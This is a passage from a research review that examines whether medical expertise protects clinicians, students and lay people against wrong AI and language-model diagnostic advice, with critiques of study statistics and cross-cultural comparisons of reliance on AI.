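A larger study of radiographers, who take X-rays and in Britain sometimes report on them, gives a weaker result. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers online. Each participant judged three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, chosen at random from 21. They answered before seeing any AI output, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally the AI's answer. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

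On the examinations that the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points (from 59.0% to 49.4%) and qualified radiographers' by 4.3 (from 68.6% to 64.3%). These figures average the accuracy on each examination. Counting every decision equally, using the paper's totals, gives falls of 6.4 and 4.1 points, which reduces the difference between the two groups' falls by more than half. The final figures are based on 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and the groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition.

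Students said significantly more often than radiographers that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (33% of the time, compared with 19%). These figures cover both right and wrong advice, so they show that students deferred more, but not that the AI misled them more. When the AI was right, radiographers' accuracy rose by 14.7 points and students' by 13.0. If these differences are real, the radiographers rejected more bad advice without losing the benefit of good advice. About 43% of participants did the task on a mobile phone, which would have made fine fractures hard for anyone to spot.

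### What the ratios in the eardrum study mean

Hedman and colleagues reported that wrong AI advice misled people steadily less as their years of clinical work increased. Their main evidence is the "automation bias" ratio. A value of 1 seems to mean that people gave up half of their right answers when the AI was wrong. A second ratio, "detrimental algorithmic aversion", appears to be the number of wrong answers people kept when the AI was right, divided by the number they corrected.

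| | Medical students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| "Automation bias" ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Right answers abandoned when the AI was wrong | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| "Detrimental algorithmic aversion" ratio | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | 48% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

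The most experienced doctors abandoned fewer right answers than students did and corrected more of their wrong ones. We would expect this if they were better at telling good advice from bad, but not if they simply ignored the AI. A third ratio, "technological impact", compares errors made without AI to those made with it. It was above 1 in every group, so the AI did more good than harm overall.

The protection from clinical experience looks modest, however, and may not be real. Only three photographs came with wrong advice, so the students' 47% comes from about 57 right answers and the doctors' 58% from about 77. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points in the students' favour to 28 in the doctors'. Many of the students' right answers may also have been guesses.

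### Specialists and other doctors

Gaube and colleagues compared doctors by specialty instead of years of experience. They sent eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

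The radiologists were more accurate overall than the other doctors, but wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice among radiologists, and about 38 points lower among the other doctors. The researchers chose at random which cases came with wrong advice for each doctor, so harder cases can't explain these differences.

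Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to anyone's accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI. They also marked down wrong advice two and a half times as much as the other doctors did. Their training evidently helped them notice that something was wrong with the advice, but it didn't always stop them from giving the wrong diagnosis.

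The paper describes 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors as susceptible because they gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected the wrong advice both times. None of the measured characteristics, including years of experience, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

Two cases per doctor are too few to show which doctors are susceptible to wrong advice. Judging from the percentages, radiologists got about half of the wrong-advice cases right. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, luck alone would have led a quarter of them to fail both and a quarter to pass both, which is close to what happened. The other doctors got about 38% right, and luck alone would have led 39% of them to fail both. Most of the variation between individuals could therefore be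 chance, which years of experience can't predict. The sample also had few veteran doctors, since 72% of participants were between 25 and 34.

The difference between the specialties is harder to dismiss, with a rough 95% interval of 3 to 26 percentage points. But nobody read the X-rays without advice, so some of the 42% may have failed both cases because they couldn't have diagnosed them anyway.

### Training in the task

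If skill at a specific task protects people from wrong AI advice, training in that task should matter more than time since medical school. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this with 20 radiology residents in Turkey. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging. All 20 read 15 written descriptions of breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For every case, the estimate agreed with the expert opinion on half of the survey forms and contradicted it on the other half.

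The junior residents chose the right next step in 45% of cases when the AI's estimates were wrong and 77% when the estimates were right. The senior residents did so in 89% and 91% of cases, respectively. In the cases written to describe cancer, a falsely low estimate cut the juniors' accuracy from 92% to 48%. The seniors also noticed the errors. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong, while the juniors' fell only from 4 to 3.

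This difference is far larger than the one in the eardrum study, and the design probably explains part of it. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so anyone who knew what a suspicious finding sounds like could easily spot them. The residents read descriptions instead of images, which removed the hardest part of the job. The senior group had both more years of experience and the rotation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The study collected no unaided answers, but the seniors had little room to improve with right advice, and wrong advice hardly lowered their accuracy.

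Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. They asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide from case notes whether children needed an autism evaluation, with or without software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a decision. When the software was wrong, participants who had completed their medical training were right in four of six decisions (67%), and trainees were right in none of four.

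The cases further weaken the comparison. The software misdiagnosed two children, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes for one of them saying that the child had autism. On that child, trainees without the software were right three times out of four, while fully trained clinicians without it were wrong both times. Medical training is unlikely to make people worse at recognizing a diagnosis stated in the notes, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of experience.

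### Doctors with no relevant knowledge

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors could learn from experience that an AI was wrong. They recruited participants through Prolific, which filtered for people working as doctors, and asked them to confirm their profession, but nobody checked their qualifications independently. The two final samples had 105 and 118 people, with an average of 13 and 11 years of professional experience respectively.

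Participants imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

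Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Participants still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others.

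The high ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who got better. Participants may have judged the drug by how often their treated patients recovered, without allowing for those who would have recovered anyway. Someone who treats 89% of 30 patients sees only about three untreated ones, so participants who believed the label missed most of the evidence that could have shown them it was wrong.

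The experiments show that people with medical degrees can still be misled by a wrong label, but they don't test clinical skill. The disease was invented, so doctors had no experience treating it and their training gave them no independent answer. The experiments also don't show that doctors are as easily misled as lay people. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among internet users in an earlier study, but that study didn't describe the labels as coming from an AI, and nobody has tested both groups together.

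### Experience and the overall benefit of AI

The largest relevant study seems to contradict the idea that experience matters. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 15 findings was present. The researchers measured how much closer these estimates were to the truth when the radiologists could see the AI's own probabilities.

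With AI, the half of radiologists who benefited most improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit. When Yu and colleagues used all three to predict who would gain more, the radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and those they expected to gain less improved by 0.09. Both estimates were uncertain by about 0.3 points either way.

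Measured skill didn't predict the benefit either, though it would have seemed to if the researchers had been less careful. For example, two radiologists whose estimates are normally off by 10 points might, by chance, be off by 13 and 7 on the unaided cases. With an AI that makes no difference, both would be off by 10. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, the AI would appear to help the "weak" radiologist by 3 points and hurt the "strong" one by 3, even though they are equally skilled.

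To avoid this problem, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another, a method known as split sampling. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add roughly a third of a point of benefit from AI. With separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Studies of wrong advice can have the same problem. If researchers judge skill by people's correct answers on the test cases, some of those answers will be lucky guesses, which people readily abandon, so skill will look less protective than it is.

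The AI's accuracy did matter. On average, radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, and got worse by 16.8 when it was off by more than 80. Overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size. But the paper doesn't report whether large errors worsened inexperienced radiologists' estimates more than those of experienced ones, which is the comparison the mammogram and aneurysm studies make.

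### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when overall benefit and resistance to errors are considered separately. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, its right advice raises accuracy by 5 points for beginners and 2 for experts, and its wrong advice lowers accuracy by 35 points for beginners and 8 for experts. The average gain is then 1 point for both beginners (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 35) and experts (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8). A study of overall benefit would find that experience makes no difference, even though wrong advice lowers beginners' accuracy by more than four times as much as experts'.

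Something like this may have happened among the 140 radiologists, since very large AI errors were rare. The AI was off by more than 80 points in 371 readings and within 20 points in 176,130. In the aneurysm study, beginners gained the most from AI, finding every real aneurysm, up from 69% without it, but they were also the most swayed by false alarms. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes the same point about junior doctors in general, but in its own data emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors can gain a lot too.

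For the same reason, a study that finds larger benefits for juniors is weak evidence of who resists mistakes. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, senior residents detected 55.4% of cancers without AI support and 64.1% with it. Consultants went from 68.5% to 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have had less to learn from the AI, or they may have ignored good advice, but neither explanation would show how they respond to bad advice.

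Small groups and inconsistent labels account for more of the disagreement. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more, but many of its experience groups contained only one reader. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on lung nodules, couldn't reliably compare junior and senior readers because the studies defined "junior" so differently. Labels also vary across the experiments on wrong advice, where a "moderately experienced" reader had about a year of practice with mammograms in one experiment and was a board-certified radiologist in another.

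The range of experience probably matters as well. The studies with the largest differences compared people who were still learning the task with people who had mastered it. About half of the radiologists in the chest X-ray study had more than six years of experience, and the doctors in the specialty comparison had all finished medical school. Learning to do a task may protect people a great deal from wrong advice, while another ten years of doing it may add little. No study has tested this directly, but it fits the results better than steady gains with each year of practice.

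Experience may protect clinicians less against wrong AI advice when the advice is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. A specialist can see at a glance that a loop of artery isn't an aneurysm, but she may have no quick way to check a predicted risk of death.

A hospital shouldn't rely on job titles to decide which staff need a second reader. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist's response to the AI on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients. The test would need readings done without the AI and many of the system's real mistakes, because mostly correct advice would show who benefits from the AI but not who is misled by it. A resident who has just finished a breast-imaging rotation might do better on the test than a consultant who hasn't read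 a mammogram for a year.

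## Doctors, medical students and lay people using language models

The AI systems in the mammogram and aneurysm studies gave a rating or marked a spot on a scan. A large language model can also explain its answer in fluent prose. This could make expertise matter more, because a doctor can check the explanation against what she knows and a patient may not be able to. It could also make expertise matter less, since a well-written argument might persuade a doctor who would have dismissed a bare recommendation. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident text increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

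### Skin diagnoses with four kinds of explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) came close to such a test. In one experiment, 623 lay people with a mean age of 33 judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In the other, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases.

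Roughly half of the participants answered alone and then again after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The rest saw the diagnosis from the start and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. The researchers also varied what came with the diagnosis: only a confidence figure, a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can process images. Separate image classifiers made the diagnoses, and the researchers instructed GPT-4V to justify every diagnosis, including the wrong ones.

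With AI, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The AI was correct on 10 of the 12 moles each person assessed, but each of its two mistakes lowered accuracy more than each correct answer raised it.

| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | Change in lay accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
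| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

GPT-4V's explanations had the largest effect both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Compared with the confidence figure alone, they widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by about 11 points (p = .03), though the change was not significant for right advice (p = .18) or wrong advice (p = .11) separately. This is reasonable evidence that the explanations made lay people follow the AI more. But when the AI was wrong, the 21-point fall with an explanation wasn't reliably worse than the 15-point fall without one.

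If people kept reacting the same way, an AI with these explanations would have to be right at least 61% of the time to avoid lowering their overall accuracy. Almost all of the benefit came from harmless moles, which lay people became 11 points better at recognising, while their accuracy on melanomas hardly changed (p = .55). The greatest danger for someone worried about a mole is that the AI calls a melanoma harmless, but the figures for wrong advice combine this mistake with false alarms.

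Part of the effect may come from GPT-4V's prompt, which limited it to listing reasons it was certain of and adding nothing else, so it couldn't express doubt about the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made its tone more confident. A chatbot that made its own diagnosis and expressed uncertainty might have misled fewer people.

### Whether the doctors resisted wrong diagnoses

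When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. The differences ranged from 0 to 2.1 points across the four kinds of explanation, and none was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch bad explanations.

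But without AI, these physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and the correct diagnosis was among their three choices in only 16.1%. Wrong advice therefore could not lower their accuracy much, which is the floor effect described earlier.

Xu and colleagues chart the most relevant figure, the physicians' unaided accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong, but don't print the number. About 76 physicians answered alone first, and each saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses. If their unaided accuracy on these cases was also about 11.5%, together they would have had around 20 right answers that the AI could have led them to change, or about five for each kind of explanation.

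Lay people's accuracy fell by 21 points from around 70%. If the AI's mistakes were on moles of average difficulty, this means lay people lost about 30% of their right answers. If physicians had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points. The study could hardly have detected a drop that small, because its comparisons between kinds of explanation were uncertain by about 12 points either way.

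Accuracy also can't show what happened in the other 88% of cases. If the correct diagnosis is atopic dermatitis, a physician who switches from psoriasis to the AI's suggestion of Lyme disease has deferred to wrong advice, but her accuracy stays at zero. The physicians took a good deal of advice, because with AI their first choices were right about 33% of the time and the correct diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time. They might still have rejected the wrong suggestions, since recognising a disease when someone names it is easier than thinking of it unprompted. Researchers could check by counting how often the physicians' typed answers changed to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

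The difference between lay people and physicians is therefore weak evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice. As Xu and colleagues point out, the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Lay people chose between two answers, while physicians had to name a disease from a photograph, without a medical history or examination. Giving the physicians the mole task would have been a better test. They would probably have scored above 70% alone, so wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy a lot.

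The physicians averaged 34 years of age and six years in practice, but the supplement's analyses of physicians include an "under 18" age category, so at least one participant seems to have given the wrong age or profession.

### Students, physicians and the "deferential" label

Medical students did the same task as the physicians, so difficulty did not differ between the two groups. Xu and colleagues report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. To test this, they labelled a participant "deferential" if that person missed every case on which the AI was wrong. After adjustment for age, knowledge of skin disease and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = .037).

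People can get this label without ever following the AI. A lay person who gets 70% of moles right alone and ignores its advice will still misjudge both of the moles the AI got wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). For physicians with an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, the figure is around three quarters, so the label mostly identifies people who didn't know the answer.

A small difference in skill could therefore explain the whole gap between students and physicians. Even if everyone had ignored the AI, the same gap would have appeared with an unaided accuracy of about 8% for students and 11.5% for physicians. The analysis adjusted for knowledge of skin disease but not for unaided accuracy. Students may well defer more, but each group's harmful switch rate would be much better evidence than this gap.

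The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were worse at the task to begin with. Deferential lay people got 65.8% of moles right alone and other lay people got 72.5%, a difference of less than one mole in 12. The two moles that the AI got wrong counted towards both the label and the unaided score, so people who found those two hard were likely to score lower alone and to be labelled deferential.

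Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article, describes physicians' resilience as increasing directly with clinical experience, but the supplement doesn't show this. Compared with people who had one to three years of medical experience, those with 10 to 20 years deferred less often (p = .02), but those with 5 to 10 years (p = .26) and more than 20 years (p = .80) did not differ significantly.

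In the lay experiment, the adjusted share of deferential people was 57.5 percentage points higher among those aged 55 to 64 than among those aged 18 to 24 (p < .001). Among people aged 65 or older, it was 17.7 points lower than in the youngest group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average age was 33, so few participants can have been in either older group. Because the increase at 55 to 64 does not continue at 65, it is more likely to reflect a few unusual people than an effect of ageing.

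### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues assigned the order at random, so their experiments can also show whether answering alone first reduces deference.

Among lay people, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the kind of explanation. None of these four differences was significant (p = .07 to .17), but all were in the same direction and of similar size, so together they are better evidence than any one alone.

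The results for physicians are less consistent. With GPT-4V's explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI answered first, or 12 points after adjustment (p = .15). The difference was 9 or 10 points with similar photographs or a heatmap (p = .41 and .20) and about zero with only a confidence figure (p = .98). Each combination of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so chance could explain this variation.

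The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment (p = .65 for lay people and .57 for physicians). It could still affect deference without changing accuracy, because the AI was right in about 80% of cases and the gains from following it more often could offset the losses.

Xu and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, contains the weaker and better-supported claim that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer is still a sensible precaution where it takes little time, but these results can't show whether it would help doctors more than patients.

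### Wrong advice to doctors who knew more of the answers

Doctors seem much less resilient to errors in AI advice when they can diagnose most of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

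| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with no errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the share of correct first choices fell by about 37 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

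The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so, like the mammogram study, it compares wrong advice with right advice, and the gap includes the missing benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. Suppose the physicians would have got 70% of the flawed cases right on their own. They got about 90% with good advice and perhaps 54% with bad advice. Roughly 20 of the 37 points would then be correct answers that good advice would have added, and the other 17 would be correct answers lost because of the errors.

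Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that medical training generally protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. These physicians had a much higher baseline accuracy than those who diagnosed skin diseases, and the model's mistakes lowered it considerably. The trial doesn't show whether the AI course helped, because all the participants had taken it. Physicians without the course might have done even worse.

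Doctors can also make too little use of a language model. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Wrong advice might have done little damage in that trial, but only because the physicians took little of the model's advice, right or wrong.

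### A warning light for doubtful advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues followed up their Pakistani trial by testing a way to reduce the damage. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

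Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = .016). We can't work out how much of the harm the cues prevented by comparing this gain with the 14-point loss in the earlier trial. The second trial used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice, so the size of the loss among its physicians is unknown.

A traffic light that turns red on a wrong diagnosis is closer to a second opinion than to a nudge, the term Qazi and colleagues use for the cues. Its value depends on whether the other models can detect the error. They may detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice more easily than one ChatGPT made itself, because language models may share the same blind spots. Expertise could also matter. An experienced physician might treat a red light as a reason to think again, while a student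 might defer to the light instead of to ChatGPT.

### Explanations and the ability to catch errors

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller explanations help experts reject an AI's mistakes, as they should if experts use explanations to check its reasoning. The study included 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, who each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

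The step-by-step argument raised physicians' accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their other results don't support this explanation very well. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. The argument doesn't seem to have made them better at catching mistakes.

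A simpler explanation is that the step-by-step advice was right more often. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right in that format, 75% with a single diagnosis and 65% with the first diagnosis on its list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step advice disappeared. Radiologists got 94% of those cases right with the step-by-step advice, 90% with the single diagnosis and 96% with the list.

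The list produced the most agreement with wrong advice. Radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list in 63% of cases when the reasons were sound and 80% when they weren't. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the list may have been wrong on harder cases. The radiologists also gave no answer before seeing the advice, and some would have made the same mistake without it. Still, these specialists often agreed with a language model's errors despite more than a decade of medical experience.

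A pilot study suggests that beginners also have trouble telling good AI advice from bad. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Those who started with the lowest accuracy gained the most.

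Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did. They could apparently tell that it had affected their answers, but not whether it had helped. Since no group reconsidered the case without a chatbot, some of the changes may have come from thinking about it longer. The pilot included no experienced doctors, so it can't show whether they would have judged the AI's influence better.

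### Which language model people used

The model matters because newer ones make fewer mistakes, and different ones. It also matters where the wrong advice came from.

| Study | Model | Source of the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4V, for explanations only | Real mistakes by separate image classifiers |
| The 2025 trial in Pakistan | ChatGPT-4o | Errors inserted by the researchers |
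| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.1 | Errors inserted by the researchers |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | The model's own mistakes |
| Hayden and colleagues | A chatbot that the abstract doesn't name | No planned errors mentioned in the abstract |

Newer models have replaced all the models named here. The results are still useful, particularly those from the two trials with inserted errors, which measured how physicians respond to a mistake rather than how often ChatGPT makes one. But people who have used a better model may have good reason to check it less. Its remaining mistakes may also be on harder cases, where even specialists have no firm answer. If so, the advantage of expertise could shrink as models improve, even while total errors fall.

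Laboratory tasks may exaggerate or understate deference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, but she may have less time to think about the AI's answer.

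*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart (p = .81), which the researchers take as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. That conclusion is too strong. If the chatbot usually suggested what a doctor would have written anyway, copying it would barely change the notes. A better test would be to check whether the chatbot's mistakes appeared in the notes.

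## What comparisons between countries have found

The experiments described so far took place in many countries, including Sweden, Japan, Turkey, Pakistan and the United States. Their results can't reliably show cultural differences because the experiments themselves differed. For example, the Pakistani physicians and the American radiologists who used language models had different cases, models and scoring. To compare countries, researchers need people in each country to do the same task with the same advice. Few studies do this, and most of those record what people think of AI rather than whether they follow its advice.

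### What the cultural variables predict

Researchers who expect countries to differ usually start from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on their values. Three of his dimensions come up repeatedly in research on AI advice. The fourth variable in the table, tightness, comes from later work.

| Variable | Meaning | Why it might increase deference | Why it might reduce deference |
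|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism and collectivism | Whether people put their own goals or their group's goals first | Collectivists may adjust more readily to other views | An AI system isn't a member of the group |
| Power distance | How far people accept unequal authority | People may check an authority's advice less | The AI may rank below the user, or contradict a human superior |
| Uncertainty avoidance | How uncomfortable people are with ambiguity | The AI offers a definite answer | The AI is unfamiliar and hard to predict |
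| Tightness | How strictly a society enforces its norms | Using an officially approved system may be the norm | Asking a qualified person may be the norm |

High power distance could predict more or less deference to AI, depending on whether people see the system as an authority. In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2018) note that people in societies with high power distance expect authority figures to be honest and competent, and so monitor them less. A junior nurse in a very hierarchical hospital might accept a dose from software that the chief physician introduced, but ignore the same software as soon as the chief physician disagrees with it. Her deference to authority would count as deference to AI only in the first case.

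Every country also has a position on all four variables at once. *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) reports that India scores higher than Western countries on both collectivism and acceptance of power distance. Either variable could explain a finding that Indians follow an AI more than Americans do, and a researcher could explain the opposite finding by saying that collectivists listen to their own group and not to a machine. Neither result would give much support to an explanation chosen after seeing the data.

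Other explanations involve religion, history and exposure to machines. In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue that Shinto and Buddhist traditions make it natural to see machines as part of the living world, whereas Western thought sets humans apart and makes machines look like rivals. They also report that some studies find warmer reactions to machines in the East and others find the opposite. The religious argument concerns how people regard robots, not whether they believe them, since someone who thinks a robot has a spirit can still be sure it is wrong about when to take her medication.

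### Choices and reliance

Agrawal and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of people's actual choices. They had 351 people from OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, and 302 people in India play a drone operator on rescue or counter-terrorism missions. Participants made eight decisions, with 30 seconds to choose among three options each time. One option had the best expected result, and another had the best chance of saving at least one person (or of hurting nobody). A human expert advised on four decisions and an AI on the other four. Both recommended the two sensible options equally often and never the third. In some versions, the human or AI made the decision and the participant could overrule it.

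People in both samples followed the AI's advice about as often as the human expert's. The estimated difference in each was at most one percentage point, with a margin of error of about four points. The ratings and rates of following advice in this table are approximate figures calculated from the paper's regression models.

| | OECD | India |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited through | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
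| Mean age | 25 | 35 |
| Women | 58% | 24% |
| Had studied mathematics | 36% | 81% |
| Rated capability of the AI (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Rated capability of the human expert (out of 7) | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Rated responsibility of the AI (out of 7) | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Decisions that matched the advice | 54% | 53% |

Participants' ratings of the AI and the human expert did not predict whose advice they followed. OECD participants thought the AI was more capable than the human expert, while Indian participants thought the reverse. Indian participants also held the AI far more responsible for the outcome.

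However, the similarity in behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because the advice may not have influenced many decisions. Since the experts alternated between the two sensible options, someone who ignored them would have matched their advice about half the time, or less often if she sometimes chose the third option. Participants' observed rates of agreement were only slightly above half. If neither adviser had much effect, we would expect no difference between them, whatever the participants' culture.

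The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the only difference in reliance it reports. According to its description of a chart, OECD participants followed advice more often in rescue missions than in counter-terrorism missions, but its regression shows that they departed from the advice about six percentage points more often in rescue missions. The chart's vertical axis runs from high to low reliance, so the description probably comes from misreading the chart.

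If the two samples had behaved differently, culture would have been only one possible explanation, because they also differed by ten years in age, by more than 30 percentage points in the share of women, and in how the researchers had recruited them. The OECD sample also mixed several cultures, with about 73% of participants from Europe, 23% from North America, and the rest mainly from Australia, Chile and Israel.

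*From OECD to India* refers to national scores for collectivism and power distance, whereas *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026) focuses on cultural tightness. In the 2026 study, 172 managers from seven countries responded to written descriptions of strategic decisions. Managers in tighter cultures relied more on AI, and a government endorsement increased their reliance further. This fits the idea that tightness encourages people to use a system once it has official approval.

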